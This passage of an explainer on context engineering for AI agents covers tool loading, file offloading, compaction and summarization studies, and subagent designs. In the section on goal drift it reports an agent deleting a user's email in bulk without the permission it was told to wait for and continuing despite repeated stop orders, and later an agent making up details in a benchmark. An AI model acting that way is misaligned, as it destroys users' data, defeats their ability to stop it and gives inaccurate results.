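Manus tried loading tools on demand and decided against it. Ji gave two reasons at the webinar. First, tool definitions sit at the front of the context, so changing them breaks the cache for everything that follows. In the illustration above, a change just before the last call would raise the cost of that call's results from about 20 cents to $5. Second, the transcript still contains calls to tools that the harness has since removed. The model may imitate those calls and try to use a tool that no longer exists, or use invalid parameters.

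Anthropic has since dealt with much of the first problem. A beta feature from September 2026 lets developers add a tool partway through a conversation by putting its definition in a new message at the end, which leaves the cache intact. A harness that only adds tools also avoids Ji's second problem, but the definitions accumulate in the context.

Manus's own solution was to need fewer tools. Its agent has 10 to 20 general functions, such as reading and writing files, running shell commands and operating a browser. The agent does everything else by running programs in a sandbox, a virtual machine isolated from other systems. Manus has installed command-line programs there for jobs such as converting file formats, transcribing speech and calling MCP tools. The prompt only names the most common programs, so the agent runs a program with the "--help" option to find out how to use it.

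For other jobs, the agent writes a Python script. If a user wants an analysis of a year of stock prices, the script does the calculations and returns a summary, so the prices never enter the context. A script can also chain steps that would otherwise take several calls.

All of this goes through the same few functions, so their definitions never change and the cache stays valid. However, the harness can't force a script to fit a fixed format, as it can with a function call. Manus ran into problems because of this when it tried doing everything through code. Ji also found command-line programs awkward for quick exchanges that the user has to follow on screen.

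### LangChain's move to files

LangChain went the same way. Its July post treats files and state fields as equal alternatives, but by November Huang was presenting the file system as one place where an agent can store, find and update any amount of context. Deep Agents comes with tools for listing, reading, writing, editing and searching files. Martin, who worked on it, told Chroma he had once assumed that an agent with n possible actions would need n tools, and that this "is not what played out." (The transcript appears to have the speakers' names swapped, so Martin's long answers are under the name of the interviewer, Jeff Huber.)

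The developer's code decides what the model reads from a state field at each step, whereas the model chooses what to read from files by searching them. Searching files suits long tasks whose needs can't be predicted, but the agent may never look for a note it needs. If the developer knows that step 9 always requires the customer's account number, the developer should still put that number in the prompt.

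By default, Deep Agents keeps its files in the agent's state, where they last for only one conversation. To keep some of them longer, the developer routes a directory, typically called /memories/, to a permanent store. The model uses file commands for both kinds of storage.

### From four groups to five

LangChain's original four groups are best understood as things a developer can do with context, and a single feature, such as the state object, may support all of them. The July post discusses the state object under write, as a place for notes; under select, because the developer chooses which fields to show the model; and under isolate, because a large tool result can be stored in a field the model doesn't see. Replacing that result with a pointer also shortens the transcript, which is the purpose of compress.

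At the October webinar, Martin used a different list.

| July 2025 | October 2025 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Offload | The new name makes it clear that material leaves the window |
| Select | Retrieve | Mostly a change of name |
| Compress | Reduce | Mostly a change of name |
| Isolate | Isolate | Now mainly about subagents, with state treated as offloading |
| None | Cache | New |

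The second list is better because its names are clearer and it removes some of the overlap. Caching differs from the other four items because it changes the price and speed of a call without changing what the model reads. It still belongs on a developer's list because it limits how the other four can be used. For example, removing old messages saves tokens but breaks the cache from the first removed message onward, so a developer who trims too often can pay more.

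Martin revised the list again in *agent design* in January 2026. He kept offloading, caching and isolation, and added giving the agent a computer, Manus's layered actions, revealing details only as the agent needs them, and updating an agent's instructions from its past sessions. Reduction no longer had its own heading. Martin told Chroma that summarizing a chat history is destructive, and that it is better to offload the history and make it searchable.

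## Compressing context and dividing it among subagents

Offloading slows the growth of a transcript but doesn't stop it, because the pointers, the model's messages and the smaller tool results stay in the window. A long enough task still fills the window, and the harness then has to remove something, which is now routine. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites data on 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions. Those that needed compaction used 44.2% of all tokens, and the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context.

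LangChain's other two groups, compress and isolate, deal with this problem.

### Trimming, summarization and reversible compaction

Trimming removes text by a fixed rule. The harness might delete the oldest messages, or replace old tool results with a note that it has cleared them. This is fast and needs no extra call to a model, but it can remove important old messages along with trivial ones.

In summarization, a model writes a shorter account of the earlier messages, and the harness replaces those messages with it. A summary can keep something from every part of the history, but the model has to guess what will matter later. Cognition trained a model specifically for summarization, which LangChain took as a sign of how much work it can require.

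Manus tries a third method first. Its harness keeps a full and a compact version of each tool call, and the compact version omits anything the agent could recover from a file. For example, a call that writes a file contains the file's path and its entire content. Once the file exists, the harness can drop the content and keep the path. Ji called this compaction, a word most developers also use for summarization. He considered it crucial that this step is reversible, because nobody can predict which old action will become important ten steps later.

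The *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus* suggests compacting about the oldest half of the tool calls and leaving the newer ones in full, because a model that sees only compact calls might imitate them and leave the content out of its own. When compaction no longer frees much space, Manus summarizes from the full versions of the calls and keeps the last few word for word. Without those last few calls, the model sometimes changed its style and tone after a summary.

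### How Deep Agents does it

Deep Agents uses much the same order. Curme and Daugherty (2026), in *Context Management for Deep Agents*, describe the procedure, which works as follows for a model with a 200,000-token window:

1. Whenever a tool returns more than 20,000 tokens, the harness saves the result to a file and leaves the file's path and first ten lines in the transcript.
2. When the context reaches 170,000 tokens, or 85% of the window, the harness cuts the content out of old calls that wrote or edited files, leaving pointers to the files.
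3. If that doesn't free enough space, a model summarizes the earlier messages under headings such as the user's intent, the files created and the next steps. About 20,000 tokens of recent messages stay as they were, and the harness writes the complete history to disk.

These defaults work less well for an agent that makes 50 tool calls, each returning 10,000 tokens. No result is large enough for step 1, and if the agent writes no files, step 2 has nothing to cut. The harness would have to summarize after about 17 calls, and about three times in the whole task. A developer whose tools return results of that size would want a lower limit in step 1.

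Ordinary benchmark runs rarely trigger a summary, so LangChain tests the procedure by lowering the threshold for summarizing from 85% of the context window to between 10% and 20%. This may hurt the agent's overall performance, but it produces many more summaries to compare. Curme and Daugherty report that adding the headings for intent and next steps improved performance, but they don't say by how much.

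LangChain also has small tests for particular failures. Some force a summary in the middle of a task and check that the agent continues toward the same objective. Others place a fact early in the conversation, force a summary that leaves it out, and then give the agent a task that requires the fact. To pass, the agent has to search the saved history.

The hidden-fact test covers the kind of loss that is easier for an agent to notice. An agent that needs a missing account number can tell it's missing and look for it. But if a summary drops an instruction not to do something, the remaining context gives the agent no reason to look for it.

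### Goal drift and the deleted inbox

An agent can lose track of the user's intent after its context is summarized. Curme and Daugherty call this "goal drift" and consider it the most insidious failure of compression. The agent may stop to ask what it should be doing, or declare an unfinished task complete. Smaller departures from the task are harder to trace to the summary.

In February 2026, Summer Yue described an agent called OpenClaw deleting email without permission, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* identifies Yue as Meta's AI alignment director. Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost the instruction in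 the process. It began deleting email in bulk. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the Mac mini to stop it.

Yue's own diagnosis that compaction played a role is plausible, but compaction can't be the whole explanation. Yue's screenshot shows that the agent kept running commands despite three new orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. Either the harness didn't pass those orders to the model in time or the model disregarded them.

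A harness can reduce the risk by never summarizing the user's instructions. This is simple when there is one instruction at the start, but harder in a long conversation where later requests replace earlier ones. For an action like deleting email, it is safer for the harness to block it until the user approves, because that rule is kept outside the context and can't be lost in a summary.

Some loss is unavoidable, because the harness compresses the history before anyone knows what the next question will be. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a problem in which one person knows the history and sends a single message to another, who must then answer a question the sender hasn't seen. The paper proves that, for a given set of questions and a given error rate, the shortest compacted context that suffices is the same length as the shortest such message,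 so no summarization prompt can produce a shorter one that still meets the error rate.

Anthropic's compaction service fell well short of the limit in their test. They gave it a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether an item was on the list. The answers after compaction were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors. This is close to the worst case for a written summary, and a well-designed agent would keep a list that long in a file. Still, the result is a good reason to save the full history, as Deep Agents does.

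Writing every summary directly from that history would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 without caching, and writing the summary takes about 26 minutes. Most agents therefore summarize a transcript that already contains their previous summary, so a detail dropped from one summary stays lost unless the agent searches for it.

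### Letting the model choose when to compress

A fixed threshold can trigger a summary in the middle of a complicated code change. LangChain's *Autonomous context compression* (March 2026) introduced a tool that lets the model trigger a summary at a better time, such as when the user moves to a new task or the agent finishes a long stretch of research. The tool keeps the same share of recent messages as the automatic procedure, which still runs at the 85% threshold.

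On Terminal-Bench 2, LangChain never saw the agent use the compression tool. This may be partly because each test is a single task, so the user never moves on to something else. In its own coding work, LangChain found that agents rarely compressed, but usually did so when it clearly helped. LangChain had deliberately made the feature conservative because a badly timed summary is disruptive.

Results in *Active Context Compression* (Verma, 2026) suggest that models compress infrequently unless firmly told to. Verma gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a similar tool on five difficult programming tasks. With mild encouragement, it compressed about twice per task, saved 6% of tokens and solved one task fewer than it did without the tool. Verma then instructed it to compress every 10 to 15 tool calls and had the harness send reminders. It compressed six times per task, saved 22.7% of tokens and solved three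 of the five tasks, the same number as without compression, but the developer was now largely deciding when it compressed. On one task, token use more than doubled because the agent had to find information again after deleting it. Five tasks are too few to establish whether compression affects accuracy.

### Larger tests of compression

Zeng and colleagues compared several strategies on LOCA-bench, their benchmark of office and shopping tasks, with 128,000 tokens of information in the environment.

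| Tasks completed (%) | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 21.3 | 38.7 | 10.7 |
| Clear old tool results | 24.0 | 40.0 | 12.0 |
| Clear old reasoning | 28.0 | 37.3 | 12.0 |
| Summarize | 24.0 | 36.0 | 13.3 |
| Tell the model how much space is left | 33.3 | 41.3 | 4.0 |
| Memory files | 30.7 | 44.0 | 8.0 |
| Call tools from code | 30.7 | 49.3 | 24.0 |

Summarizing made almost no difference. Of the 75 tasks, Gemini and DeepSeek each completed two more with it, and GPT-5.2 completed two fewer. It also increased DeepSeek's average run from 191,000 tokens to almost 1.5 million. Calling tools from code was the only strategy that helped all three models a lot. Like Manus's scripts, it keeps most tool results out of the context.

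The test was a little unfair to summarization because many runs probably never triggered it. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the harness summarized only when the context passed 200,000 tokens, but without any strategy their runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens, respectively.

Satish and colleagues ran a much larger study in September 2026 that tested 65 compression policies in nearly 35,000 runs. They used a very simple harness, three fairly small open-weight models and two sets of tasks. The main comparison covered 100 software problems from GitHub, and each agent attempted every problem three times.

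| Problems solved (%) | Qwen3.5 | Devstral Small 2 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 53.0 | 55.7 | 41.0 |
| Delete the oldest messages | 44.3 | 55.7 | 38.3 |
| Clear old tool results at a threshold | 53.7 | 53.0 | 38.7 |
| Clear old tool results after every step | 51.3 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| Summarize everything | 42.0 | 52.7 | 28.3 |
| Clear old tool results, then summarize | 52.0 | 54.3 | 36.3 |

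Clearing old tool results at a threshold cut Qwen's token use by 43% with no loss of accuracy. Summarizing everything saved about as many tokens but lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 percentage points. The best policy depended on the model, and clearing results after every step severely hurt Devstral's performance.

Compression could also change which problems an agent solved while barely changing the total. When Qwen's harness cleared tool results and then summarized, the agent solved 52 problems in at least two of three attempts, compared with 53 without compression. With compression, it solved seven new problems but no longer solved eight others.

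Two choices helped all three models. Keeping recent messages word for word instead of summarizing them raised success by 6.7 to 8.7 points, and clearing tool results before writing a summary with fixed headings raised it by 7.7 to 9.7 points. Both results support the order that Manus and Deep Agents use. Compared with a free-form summary of everything, the headings alone changed Qwen's and GLM's scores by a point or less and lowered Devstral's by 5.4 points, so LangChain's improvement from new headings may not carry over to other models.

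Compression did worse on 40 command-line tasks. With Qwen, 11 of 12 policies lowered success by 5 to 13 points, and every policy slowed the agent down, even though most cut token use by well over half. The agents made extra calls, and writing summaries took time. Satish and colleagues suspect that a programming agent can recover its place by reading the code, while command-line work depends more on what the agent saw earlier.

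Cost savings were also smaller than token savings, because rewriting the transcript breaks the cache. The study assumed that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, so compression would save even less at Claude Fable 5.2's lower rate for cached tokens.

These results probably make compression look worse than it is for very long tasks. The thresholds in the software tests were only about 10,000 to 21,000 tokens, far below Deep Agents' 170,000, and at that length the agents had little to gain from a shorter context. Even within this range, having Qwen's harness summarize at 20,000 tokens instead of 10,000 raised success on a smaller set of 25 problems from 50.7% to 62.7%. But an agent whose window is full can't wait any longer and must either compress its context or stop.

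### What a subagent receives and returns

A subagent avoids some of this by keeping the material out of the main transcript. The main agent writes a task description, and the harness starts a second agent whose context window contains little else. The subagent runs its own loop and returns a final answer. If it reads 100,000 tokens of web pages and returns a 1,000-token answer, the main agent's transcript grows by only about 1,000 tokens plus the task description.

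Anthropic built its research product this way. A lead agent plans the work and starts three to five subagents at once, giving each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Willison (2025) quotes the company's June 2025 account at length in his post *Anthropic* and writes that it overcame his skepticism about multi-agent systems.

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly and sequentially and failed.

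Multi-agent systems also typically use nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. Anthropic reported that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. It acknowledged that multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem," so we can't tell from the 90.2% gain how much came from separate context windows.

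### Anthropic and Cognition

Cognition published "Don't Build Multi-Agents" in the same week as Anthropic's account. Its central argument was that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." In his session with jxnl.co, Yan gave the example of building a clone of the game Flappy Bird, with one subagent making the background and another making the bird. Each has to choose a visual style without seeing what the other chose, so the main agent has to combine two pieces that don't match.

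Chase argued that the two companies mostly agreed. Subagents can read in parallel because two searches rarely interfere with each other, but subagents that write are much harder to coordinate. Anthropic's system fits this rule, since its subagents search and a single agent writes the whole report in one call. Anthropic had also warned that most coding has fewer independent tasks than research does.

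Reading in parallel has its own problems. When Anthropic's lead agent gave subagents short instructions, such as to research "the semiconductor shortage," one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions of the system also started 50 subagents for simple questions.

Cognition (2026) revised its position on April 22 in Yan's article "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working." Yan wrote that a narrower class of system now works, in which several agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded," meaning that only one agent at a time makes changes. Chase had made a similar point ten months earlier. One example is a separate agent that reviews code. According to ZenML's summary, it finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. Those figures are encouraging, but they don't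 include a comparison with one agent reviewing its own work.

### Passing instructions or the full history

Ji agreed with Cognition's warning, but Manus still uses subagents in two ways. If a task has a short, clear instruction and only the result matters, the subagent receives just the instruction. For example, when a subagent searches a codebase for a particular piece of code, the main agent doesn't need to know how the subagent found it.

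If the task depends on many earlier steps, the subagent receives the entire transcript, along with its own system prompt and tools. Ji's example was writing a long research report, which draws on all the earlier searches and notes. Saving those to files and having the subagent read them could take more time and tokens than sharing the transcript.

Sharing the history is also expensive, because the subagent's different instructions come first and prevent it from reusing the main agent's cache. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a 150,000-token history costs $1.20 to read as ordinary input and $0.03 from the cache. A shared history also doesn't fully answer Cognition's objection, because each Flappy Bird subagent would know every decision made before it started but wouldn't see what the other decided afterward.

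### One agent or several

LangChain ran its own comparison in June 2025. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, Fu-Hinthorn (2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 customer service tasks from a retail benchmark and added up to six unrelated subjects, such as pharmacy and car repair, each with 19 tools and a set of instructions. In the single-agent design, one agent had all the tools and instructions in its context. In the "swarm" design, specialized agents handed the conversation to one another and spoke to the customer directly. In the "supervisor" design, one agent delegated the work to the others, and only that agent spoke to the customer.

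The single agent was slightly better with one unrelated subject, but its score fell sharply with two or more, and its token use kept rising. The supervisor did slightly worse than the swarm because it introduced mistakes when paraphrasing the specialists' answers. Its score improved by nearly 50% with fixes that included letting it forward an answer unchanged and removing handoff messages from the specialist's context.

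This test is good evidence that irrelevant tools and instructions hurt an agent, but weaker evidence that teams of agents help. Every task needed only one specialist, so the agents never had to combine their work. A single agent that loaded only the retail tools might have done just as well.

Teams of agents compare less favorably with single agents in tests with equal budgets than they did in Anthropic's test. Next Gen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system* (2026) reports that when Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela at Stanford gave one agent as much computation as a whole team, it matched or beat the team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared 180 configurations with matched budgets on four benchmarks. Adding agents helped when a task divided into separate parts, but could severely reduce performance when each step depended on the one before.

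An agent also has to delegate well. On LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of tasks in a plain loop but only 26.7% in Anthropic's own agent harness, which offers subagents among other features. In the transcripts, Zeng and colleagues saw Claude start many subagents to collect quizzes and assignments without giving the subagents the tools to do it. Claude then had to do the work itself with much of its context used up, and it made up some of the details.

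Fu-Hinthorn had expected multi-agent systems to become more common, and LangChain now includes subagents in Deep Agents. But LangChain cautions developers in its documentation that a single agent with the right tools and prompt can often achieve similar results.
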